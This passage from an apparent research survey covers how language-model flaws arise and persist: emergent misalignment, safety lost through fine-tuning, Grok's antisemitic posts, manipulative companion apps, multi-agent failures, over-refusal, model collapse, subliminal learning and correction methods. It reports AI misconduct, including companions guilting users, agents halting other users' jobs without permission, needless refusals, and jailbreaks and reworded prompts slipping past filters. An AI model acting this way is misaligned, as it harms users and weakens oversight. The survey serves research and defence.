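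This is strong evidence that the pattern existed before the harmful training, but it doesn't show that the pattern came from pretraining, because the Qwen model had already been through post-training. Removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the bad behaviour it was being trained on, so the lack of wider misalignment is less surprising. The security-course control did not work in this model, because fine-tuning on insecure code produced 1.8 to 5.2 percent misaligned answers and the version with the educational explanation produced 4.5 to 8.0 percent.

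In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tried to find where such features come from. They first fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, which produced misaligned answers 17 to 35 percent of the time, compared with at most 0.4 percent after harmless training. They then searched a million web documents from a public collection, which had to stand in for the models' actual pretraining data. The documents that most strongly activated the relevant features included stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The stories may have taught the models what a villain is like, but something about the answer format or the wording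 seems necessary to make the assistant act like one.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) adds that activations from both base and instruction-tuned models partly predicted which questions would get misaligned answers after fine-tuning. This also suggests that earlier training influences the result of fine-tuning.

Another explanation, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports, is that narrow fine-tuning wears away safety training. This cannot be the whole cause, because fine-tuning on bad advice also produced broad misalignment when Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. That model gave some harmful answers before the fine-tuning, but only in a few narrow areas.

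Fine-tuning may also damage what the model learned earlier. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o's characters became cruder after training on either secure or insecure code. It chose the highest or lowest rating 19 percent of the time before this training, 48 percent after training on secure code, and 73 percent after training on insecure code.

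The best explanation is probably that pretraining teaches a model to imitate hostile characters and fine-tuning makes the assistant behave like one. Better pretraining text may not prevent this. *Alignment Pretraining* compared four models whose pretraining text portrayed AI differently. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports advice, even those that had behaved best beforehand.

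Emergent misalignment seems easy to reduce with further training, but some of it can remain. Wang and colleagues reduced it to 0.1 percent with about 120 examples of secure code, and to 0.5 percent with a similar amount of correct health advice. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites a study in which general tests no longer detected the misalignment after training on harmless data, but it remained intact on prompts that resembled the original bad examples. A company that repairs a model this way should test it on such prompts as well.

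### Safety lost through ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a chatbot can weaken its safety training even when the examples are ordinary. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small Llama and Mistral models on two general instruction datasets with all safety-related questions removed. After fine-tuning on either dataset, both models complied with substantially more of the 440 harmful requests in the test than they had before.

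After four passes through one dataset, a Llama model complied with 73 or 82 percent of the requests, depending only on the random seed. Safety declined much less when the researchers used the same procedure to train Llama on its own answers to the same questions, which suggests that the unfamiliar content or style of the original answers caused most of the decline.

Other studies found smaller or inconsistent effects. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained models with 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on health, legal and financial data. Among those with safety training, compliance with harmful requests rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points, and by 10.3 points in the worst case. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts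 and found lower violation rates in seven of the medical models. The average difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Paramkusham's study also shows that a small scoring error can look like a loss of safety. Its scoring program identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but". The program initially missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe, which made one Llama model's rate of harmful compliance look several times higher than it was.

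Specialised training data may also contain dangerous advice. HealthCareMagic-100k is a widely used collection of 100,000 medical questions and answers. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to score every answer for patient safety, and only 27.68 percent counted as relatively safe. A developer who trains on the rest may teach a chatbot to give overconfident diagnoses, even if the original model gave safer answers. This differs from emergent misalignment because the model would be copying bad advice from its training data.

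### New instructions for Grok

A change to a chatbot's instructions can cause harm within hours. On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and praised Hitler. NPR reported that it also called itself "MechaHitler".

In an apology on 12 July, xAI blamed an update to the software that prepared Grok's input, and said the underlying language model was not at fault. The update was active for 16 hours and included instructions to speak bluntly without worrying about offending politically correct people, and to match the tone and context of the post being answered. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to repeat extremist views from users' posts when it should have declined to respond. xAI deleted the instructions it held responsible, which it said it had found by removing parts of the prompt and testing the results.

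If xAI's account is right, the same weights had behaved differently the day before, so a test of the model without the new instructions would have missed the problem. But xAI did not publish its measurements, and it had an interest in blaming the instructions rather than the model. The instructions also can't have taught Grok who Hitler was or how antisemites write, which it must have learned in training. Another model might have responded less badly to the same prompt.

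### Companions, memory and long conversations

Sycophancy, which preference training can strengthen, becomes more dangerous when a product encourages people to keep talking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has a 2 percent chance of endorsing a user's delusion in each reply. If the replies were independent, the chance of at least one endorsement in 100 replies would be

$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 0.87$$

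In a real conversation, each reply depends on earlier ones because the chatbot receives them as input, so endorsing a user's belief once can make it more likely to do so again. A memory feature can then carry the belief into a new conversation. A companion persona adds instructions to act as an affectionate friend or partner, which may make the chatbot less likely to contradict the user or suggest talking to someone else.

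OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that safety training could become less effective as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but give a harmful answer after many messages.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users, those shares would be roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These figures do not measure how many people the chatbot harmed, since many would have been unwell anyway.

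*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports mixed evidence on dependence from a four-week trial with 981 participants, run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned text or voice and the type of conversation, but participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, so loneliness may have caused heavy use as well as resulted from it.

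Some companion apps also try to keep users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found appeals to guilt and similar tactics in more than a third of the replies to users who said goodbye. The wellness app Flourish did not use these tactics, so a companion product can work without them. The review *Ask ChatGPT* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) lists harassment, domination and encouragement of self-harm among the other behaviours researchers have recorded in AI companions.

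Families have sued chatbot companies over several deaths. Megan Garcia alleged in 2024 that Character.AI's chatbots had drawn her 14-year-old son into an abusive relationship before he killed himself. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused his death. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and they blame features such as memory and displays of human-like empathy. In a court filing that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death.

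### Teams of agents

An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs or sending messages. A team of agents can behave less safely than one agent that uses the same model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but missing a case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000.

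No solution could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27. Even perfect choices would cost an average of

$$\frac{27\times4{,}000+73\times500}{100}=\$1{,}445$$

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers on a task in which the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

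More capable models do not always have a larger gap. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. On consulting proposals, some for unethical projects such as evading sanctions, Opus 4.1 had the clearest gap.

Much of the sepsis gap came from what the researchers call diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on one part, and teams were less likely to test the whole system, notice missed cases or try to fix them. Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on average. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the difference was 3.9 points, so the behaviours statistically explained

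$$\frac{24.1-3.9}{24.1}\approx 84\%$$

of it. This is a correlation, and a Claude model identified the behaviours from transcripts. The explanation was also weaker for the news recommender, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only in Opus 4.7.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a document of safety requirements. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of single agents.

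Agents that work for different people can have another problem, because nobody has given them a common goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving all users with teams in which each user had their own agent. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents could message one another, as percentages of the best achievable outcome.

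| Shared resource | Separate agents | One coordinator | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | A lead agent told to maximise the value of completed jobs |
| Queue for software changes | 81% | 92% | Telling agents which changes mattered most |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | Instructions to book urgent patients the same day |
| Group orders and bookings | About half the coordinator's rate | See previous column | Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages |

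The causes differed between settings. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or reduced other users' jobs without permission. When teams placed group orders, a message about someone's request was sent in at least 94 percent of completed orders, but the paying agent received it before paying in only 47 to 67 percent.

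A remedy that worked in one setting could fail in another. Letting only a lead agent complete the group orders was hardly better than rerunning the failed orders. When Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed orders with the checkout block, Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 percent of cases, compared with 45.5 percent without any change.

Agents can also harm one another's users without communicating, if they all respond to information in the same way. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 GPT agents a tip about which road to take. When the tip came with a warning that others might follow it, the agents crowded onto one road, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. A test of one agent would not have revealed the delay,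 because it came from many agents making the same choice.

### Refusals that do not fit the product

Caution that makes sense in a public chatbot can make a specialised product less useful or even unsafe. An assistant for a butcher's supply shop might refuse to say which knife cuts best through joints. A nurse in a clinic might ask what dose of a painkiller is dangerous and get suicide-prevention advice instead of an answer.

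Whether a refusal is sensible depends on who is likely to ask. Let $p$ be the share of people who would misuse an answer, $H$ the harm each would do with it and $B$ the benefit to each legitimate user. Refusing does more good than answering if

$$pH>(1-p)B$$

Suppose that $H$ is 1,000 times $B$. If one in 100 users of a public chatbot would misuse the answer, the left side is about ten times the right side, so the chatbot should refuse. If only one in 100,000 users of a hospital tool would misuse it, the left side is about a hundredth of the right side, so the tool should answer. These numbers are invented, but they show how a developer and a hospital could reasonably want different behaviour from the same model.

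Models can also refuse harmless questions because of a single word. Röttger and colleagues tested this in *XSTest* (2023) with 250 safe questions, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Llama 2 with its standard system prompt refused 38 percent of them outright. Newer models may do much better, but the test shows that safety measures can create a problem the base model did not have.

Excessive caution may also explain some failures in the clinic simulation by Paliskara and colleagues. When Sonnet 5's agents failed to book an urgent patient in time, they often offered a waiting list, self-care advice or the emergency department instead. They did so for 53 percent of these patients when the patients gave all the details in one call, and for 78 percent when they gave the details over several calls. The study did not test whether safety training caused this. Every set of instructions that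 improved the results included one not to send urgent patients elsewhere.

Fine-tuning can change the balance, but it can go too far in either direction. Shi and colleagues trained their medical models to minimise

$$\rho L_{\text{safety}}+(1-\rho)L_{\text{task}}$$

where the two losses measure how poorly the model predicts the safety examples and the ordinary medical examples. A higher $\rho$ gives more weight to safety. They cite earlier findings that too much safety training can cause needless refusals, and they asked for their safer training answers to remain useful to patients.

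A clinic that only rents access to a model may be unable to retrain it this way. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that switching models can also be costly once a company has built an application around the peculiarities of the first model. The clinic may then have to keep a tool that refuses questions its staff need answered.

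## Model outputs that return to later training data

Text written by chatbots can become training data for later models. Some of it gets there by accident, when people publish it on websites that developers later collect for pretraining. Developers also use model outputs on purpose. In distillation, for example, a new model (the student) learns to imitate answers written by a strong model (the teacher). Either way, a flaw that first appeared in one model's post-training can enter the next model's training data.

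### Machine-written text on the web

In August 2026, about 24 percent of web pages contained text that a model had written or edited, according to Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They examined 5.1 million pages from the Common Crawl archive, from which many developers take pretraining text. The share was close to zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share was 29.5 percent for .com sites but about 6 percent for .edu and .gov sites.

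Programs that detect machine-written text make many mistakes, so Visokay and colleagues corrected for them. They treated anything the detectors flagged on pages from before 2022 as a false alarm, and used labelled texts to estimate how much the detectors miss. Their 95 percent interval for the overall share is 22.9 to 24.4 percent.

The real uncertainty is larger, since two studies using the same detector reached very different estimates. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) put the machine-written share at 10 percent of English-language pages in July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8 percent for pages only in English. Pew did not correct for the detector's errors, but this cannot explain the whole gap. If the detector catches about 72 percent of machine-written English text, as it did in tests on unfamiliar material, Pew's figure would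 rise only to about 14 percent. The detector also flagged about 1 percent of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5 percent of the older English-only pages in the other study, so the two teams must have chosen different settings or different kinds of page. For example, Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text.

New web pages contain much more machine-written text than old ones. Pew Research Center found signs of it on 35 percent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, though only 10 to 15 percent of all pages are dated. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) classified whole English-language sites and found that at least 20.9 percent of those archived between January and July 2026 were mostly machine-written prose, up from 2.0 percent in late 2022.

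The share of machine-written text in a model's pretraining data could be higher or lower than on the web, because developers discard most pages and may add synthetic text. A developer who favours well-known sites would collect less unintended machine-written text, since Visokay and colleagues found such text on 11.6 percent of pages from the most linked-to sites and 27.5 percent of pages from the least linked-to.

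### Training each model on the previous one's outputs

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this loop. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. For every 64 tokens of the collection, the model wrote the next 64, which produced an artificial collection of the same size. The researchers fine-tuned the next model on this artificial text, had it write another collection, and continued for nine generations.

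The researchers tested each model on real articles and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step. The model fine-tuned on real text scored 34, and models trained only on generated text scored 20 to 28 points worse. When they mixed in a random tenth of the original articles in every round, performance fell only slightly.

Model collapse is a decline in language models when each generation is trained on the previous generation's output. In one example, researchers gave the models a passage about medieval church towers to continue. The first model wrote about architecture, but the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

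Rare content disappears first because each model learns from a limited sample. If a fact appears in a share $q$ of passages, the chance that $M$ generated passages all leave it out is

$$(1-q)^M$$

A fact that appears in one of every 1,000 passages will be missing from about 37 percent of samples of 1,000 passages. If the next model trains only on a sample that lacks the fact, neither it nor its successors can learn it. A fact in one of every ten passages would almost never disappear this way. Later generations of models also wrote text that the first model would never have produced, so new errors accumulated as rare content disappeared.

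The experiment probably exaggerated how quickly the loss happens. Its models generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which leaves out unusual wording even when a model has learned it.

### Adding outputs to the original text

Collapse is largely avoidable if developers keep the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 9 to 125 million weights from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size. The next model was trained on only the new stories in one version of the experiment, and on the new stories plus all the earlier ones in the other.

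When newly generated stories replaced the old ones, error on test stories rose with each generation of models. When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones instead, the error stayed level or fell. The larger amount of data does not explain the difference, because models still got worse when an equally large collection of only generated stories replaced the old ones.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of this result for simple linear models. If outputs replace the data, every generation adds the same amount of error, so after $n$ generations the error is $n$ times as large as after the first. If outputs accumulate, generation $i$ adds only $1/i^2$ as much, because the new outputs are a shrinking part of the data. The total then has a limit:

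$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\frac{1}{16}+\dots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx1.64$$

This guarantee depends on the kind of model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves a similar result for a broader class of models under standard statistical assumptions. It also constructs artificial cases in which models collapse quickly even though the original data remains in the training set.

Rare content can also disappear even when the average error is low. In a test with photographs of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulating data greatly slowed the decline. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

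### A minority form over several generations

Suppose that 10 percent of the original text uses a minority form, such as a regional spelling, and that each model produces the form at only 90 percent of its share in the training data. If each model's outputs replace the data, the share after five rounds is

$$10\%\times0.9^5\approx5.9\%$$

If each model instead adds the same amount of text to all the earlier data, round $k$ multiplies the share in the data by $(k+0.9)/(k+1)$. The first round reduces the share by 5 percent, and the fifth reduces it by less than 2 percent. A developer could also build each training set by mixing original text and the newest outputs in a fixed proportion.

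| Training data for the next model | After 5 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest outputs | 5.9% | Almost 0% |
| 10% original text, 90% newest outputs | 6.9% | 5.3% |
| All earlier text plus the newest outputs | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Half original text, half newest outputs | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Keeping the original text slows the loss in every case, but the share never returns to 10 percent. With accumulation, the share keeps falling very slowly because the original text becomes a shrinking part of the total. The example assumes that people write nothing new and that developers never correct the models' tendency. Both assumptions are more pessimistic than real conditions.

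Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that developers are closer to accumulating training data than to replacing it. Older web text remains available after a model is trained, and developers already hold large collections of text from before ChatGPT. They also train on more data over time. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model and 15 trillion for Llama 3. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight different definitions of model collapse, which explains some of the disagreement. One group of researchers counts any rise in error as collapse, while another counts only a rise without limit, so the two have described the same graph in opposite ways.

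Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic decline is unlikely but that models will lose some rare content. They expect the harm to fall disproportionately on particular groups. It is unclear how much will disappear, partly because research on accumulation has mostly measured average error. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) adds that earlier work had neglected the long-term effects of models learning from one another, as happens on the web.

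### Social bias across generations

These experiments did not measure stereotypes, so they do not show whether social bias grows from one generation of models to the next. African American English could plausibly become rarer. It makes up a tiny share of pretraining text, and reward models often score it lower, so chatbots probably produce it even less often than it appears in that text.

The post-trained versions of OLMo 7B mentioned women more often than the base model did but kept the same stereotypes about who does which job. Most machine-written text on the web presumably comes from post-trained models, so later training data might also mention women more often but repeat those stereotypes.

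### Traits passed on through unrelated text

A model can also pass on a trait to another model through text that does not mention the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model receives a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard outputs containing anything other than numbers and separators. They fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists without showing it the system prompt. When they ask for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

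Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student started from the same model, but not when they started from independently chosen weights. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change $\Delta$. Its outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

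$$\Delta^{\top}(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\geq0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. If the student starts with different weights, the same change in outputs can correspond to a different internal change, so this guarantee no longer holds.

More recent experiments show that a shared starting model makes the effect much stronger but is not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained student models on number lists from teacher models that favoured one animal. They counted the runs in which the student gave that animal a higher probability than any student in a control group did. The table shows the results for Pythia models with 160 million weights.

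| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a method that developers increasingly use in post-training. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The text mentioned no animals, but the teacher's probabilities for animal words still reached the student. Removing 43 animal names from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer. Developers who check only the training text for signs of a bias could therefore miss it.

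The effect can also be fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, 50.4 percent of a student model's answers named wolves when it had the same system prompt as during fine-tuning, but only 12.9 percent did when it had none. The original model's rate was 8.9 percent. They found no effect when they trained all the weights instead of a small added set, although Tang, Anand and Paulo found one in a smaller model.

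Most of this evidence concerns harmless preferences, such as favourite animals, so it is a weak guide to how readily a social bias would spread. Testing for one trait may also be too narrow, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models can pick up traits related to the teacher model's. The risk is probably greatest when a company uses one model to write training data for another built on the same base model. Web pages mix text from many models and people, which should weaken any hidden signal.

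### Errors that people pass on

People also carry model errors into later training data. Some scientists publish papers with references that a model invented, and the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" may have reached some papers through a chatbot. It is harder to tell whether people also pick up a model's general biases in their own writing and judgments.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this in forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of a "yes" outcome for 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, so the models tended to fail on the same questions, much as hiring models tend to misjudge the same applicants. With that correlation, averaging all three reduces random error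 only as much as averaging

$$\frac{3}{1+2\times0.77}\approx1.2$$

independent forecasters (Spiro gives 1.3).

Some of this correlation would exist even if the models shared no bias, because each error includes the same unpredictable outcome. Two models that answered 50 percent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those come from other research and may not be comparable.

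Spiro tested whether the errors had spread to people by using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The combined human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20, but they also moved towards the true outcome, as forecasts should when people learn more. After accounting for this, Spiro found no statistically significant influence from the models.

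This result is weak evidence about whether transmission happens. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The second human forecast was the first one recorded after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for about two months and none of the three tested models existed. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled forecasters, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the models'.

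Spiro also compared errors by subject. Before ChatGPT, people overestimated probabilities in roughly the same subjects as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87. This suggests that the models inherited human errors from their training text. But the comparison covers only five subjects, and the correlation fell to −0.28 for later questions, a change that could be due to chance. Spiro argues that the main danger is that a model will confirm a mistake a person already makes, which would make them less likely to correct it, but the study did not test this.

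## Where a correction works and who must make it

Developers can correct a flaw before pretraining, in later training or in the finished product. An early correction reaches every product built on the model, but the developer has to make it without knowing all the ways people will use the model. A late correction can suit one product but may leave the flaw in the model's weights. Often the company best able to correct a flaw isn't accountable to the person harmed.

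### Filtering the pretraining text

Filtering works best when a harm depends on specific knowledge that few users need. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the remaining text. A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The stricter of two filters discarded every flagged document, or 8.4 percent of the main collection. The milder filter did the same except in the final part of the training data, where it kept flagged documents that a small classifier labeled harmless.

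The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on the removed subjects and equally well on unrelated ones. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training, though the stricter filter also removed harmless biology text.

The correction largely survived when O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. In its experiments, removing viral proteins from the training data made models worse at predicting viral proteins but not at predicting other proteins.

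The models trained on filtered data could still use the missing information when a prompt or a search tool supplied it. Combining fine-tuning with retrieval defeated every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried.

Filtering is less suitable for correcting a general tendency, such as writing abusive text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that removing toxic documents reduced a model's toxic output but also made the model worse at recognising toxicity. Filtering out low-quality text increased toxic output.

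Removing toxic text from training data can also make later correction harder. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo with 1 billion weights on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text. They added varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content, up to 25 percent of the total. Base models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic output. The researchers then applied a correction that pushes some of the model's activations away from toxicity as it generates text. With this correction, adding 4chan text to the training data made the output less toxic, up to a point.

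They explain this by how far the model's internal representation of toxicity overlaps with its representations of other concepts. If $v_i$ is the direction in the activations that represents concept $i$, scaled to length 1, the overlap is

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

A score of 0 means the concept has a direction to itself, and a score of 1 means it shares a direction with another concept. If toxicity overlapped strongly with slang, for example, pushing the model away from toxicity would also damage its use of slang. In a very small test model, Li and colleagues found that adding examples of a rare pattern reduced its overlap with others. In Olmo, they trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activations. On average, the classifiers were only about 1 percentage point more accurate when 25 percent of the model's training text came from 4chan than when none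 did. But there were more parts of the model where they detected toxicity especially well, and the correction acts on those parts.

The experiment covers one small model and one kind of harm. Its result also depends on somebody applying the later correction. Anyone who downloaded the base model and used it unchanged would get more toxic output than from a model trained on clean text.

The results on biology and toxicity are compatible because a model needs some idea of what abuse is to avoid it, but can avoid revealing a stranger's phone number without knowing the number. Filtering therefore seems better suited to private data than to social bias. Balancing the text is also an uncertain remedy for bias, as Steed and colleagues found using biographies.

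### Limiting the effect of one document

Developers can't find every private detail in trillions of tokens. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one piece of text can affect the model. During training, the developer caps the change that each piece can make to the weights and adds random noise. Let $M$ be the training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections that differ in a single piece. For any set $S$ of possible models,

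$$P[M(D)\in S]\leq e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger protection. Google's VaultGemma, a 2025 model with 1 billion weights, has an $\varepsilon$ of 2 and a very small $\delta$ for pieces of 1,024 tokens. Ignoring $\delta$, training on any one piece can make an outcome at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely. Google prompted the model with 50 tokens from training documents and detected no memorization. The protection lowered the model's performance to about that of ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

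Differential privacy's guarantee weakens quickly when information is repeated. If a phone number appears in five pieces, the limit for all five together is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Differential privacy also does little about stereotypes, which don't depend on any single document.

### Changing a trained model

Post-training costs much less than repeating pretraining and can change a model's answers greatly. Post-training cut Llama 3 70B's agreement with explicit racial stereotypes by more than four-fifths, although indirect tests still showed bias. It can also make a model overconfident. O'Brien and colleagues found that good post-training safeguards suppressed dangerous knowledge about as well as filtering did, but only until someone fine-tuned the model.

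Unlearning can seem to work and then fail when the model is compressed. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. When the researchers stored the weights with only 4 bits each, a common way to save memory, the figure rose to 83 percent. These methods change the weights so little that rounding can erase many of the changes. A developer who tests only the full-precision model could wrongly tell a customer that the data is gone.

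### Filters and tests in the product

Anthropic reported in 2025 that filters on inputs and outputs reduced the success rate of jailbreaks in an automated test from 86 to 4.4 percent. They raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and required about 24 percent more computation. The filters targeted information about weapons, so these figures do not show how well a filter would catch stereotypes or leaked addresses.

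Filters that look for exact text are easy to evade. Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2022 that small changes in the style of a prompt could get memorized code past the filter in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Filters can also block too much. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write certain names, including that of an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. Such a filter blocks the false claim, but it also blocks true answers about everyone with the same name.

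A filter for false statements can compare an answer with trusted documents. In an example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, a clinical guideline supports three of the four claims in an answer, so the answer scores 0.75. This is below the operator's threshold of 0.85, so the software sends the answer to a person for review. A higher threshold catches more errors but creates more false alarms. The method also needs a document that covers the question.

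Testing in the application can reveal harms that no test of the base model would show, but small tests miss a lot. Suppose that an employer wants to detect a gap $d$ between the callback rates of two age groups. To have an 80 percent chance of finding it at the usual level of statistical significance, the employer needs about

$$n=\frac{2p(1-p)(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

independent trials per group, where $p$ is the typical callback rate. For the average age gap of 5.7 points in the post-trained hiring models, with $p$ at 50 percent, $n$ is about 1,200. With only 100 trials per group, the employer would have about a 13 percent chance of detecting the gap. Giving each model the same applications with only the date changed could reduce the number needed. Testing does not remove the bias, but it tells the employer whether to change the instructions, choose another model or stop using the tool.

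| Correction | Who can make it | How it can fail later |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining text | The base model's developer | A prompt or search tool supplies the missing information |
| Differential privacy | Whoever trains or fine-tunes the model | The same detail appears in many documents |
| Post-training | Anyone able to fine-tune the model | Another company fine-tunes it again |
| Unlearning | Anyone able to change the weights | Fine-tuning or rounding brings the data back |
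| Output filter | The product's operator | Someone rewords the request, or runs the model without the filter |
| Testing in the application | The application's builder or user | The model or its documents change after the test |

### When upstream fairness limits later choices

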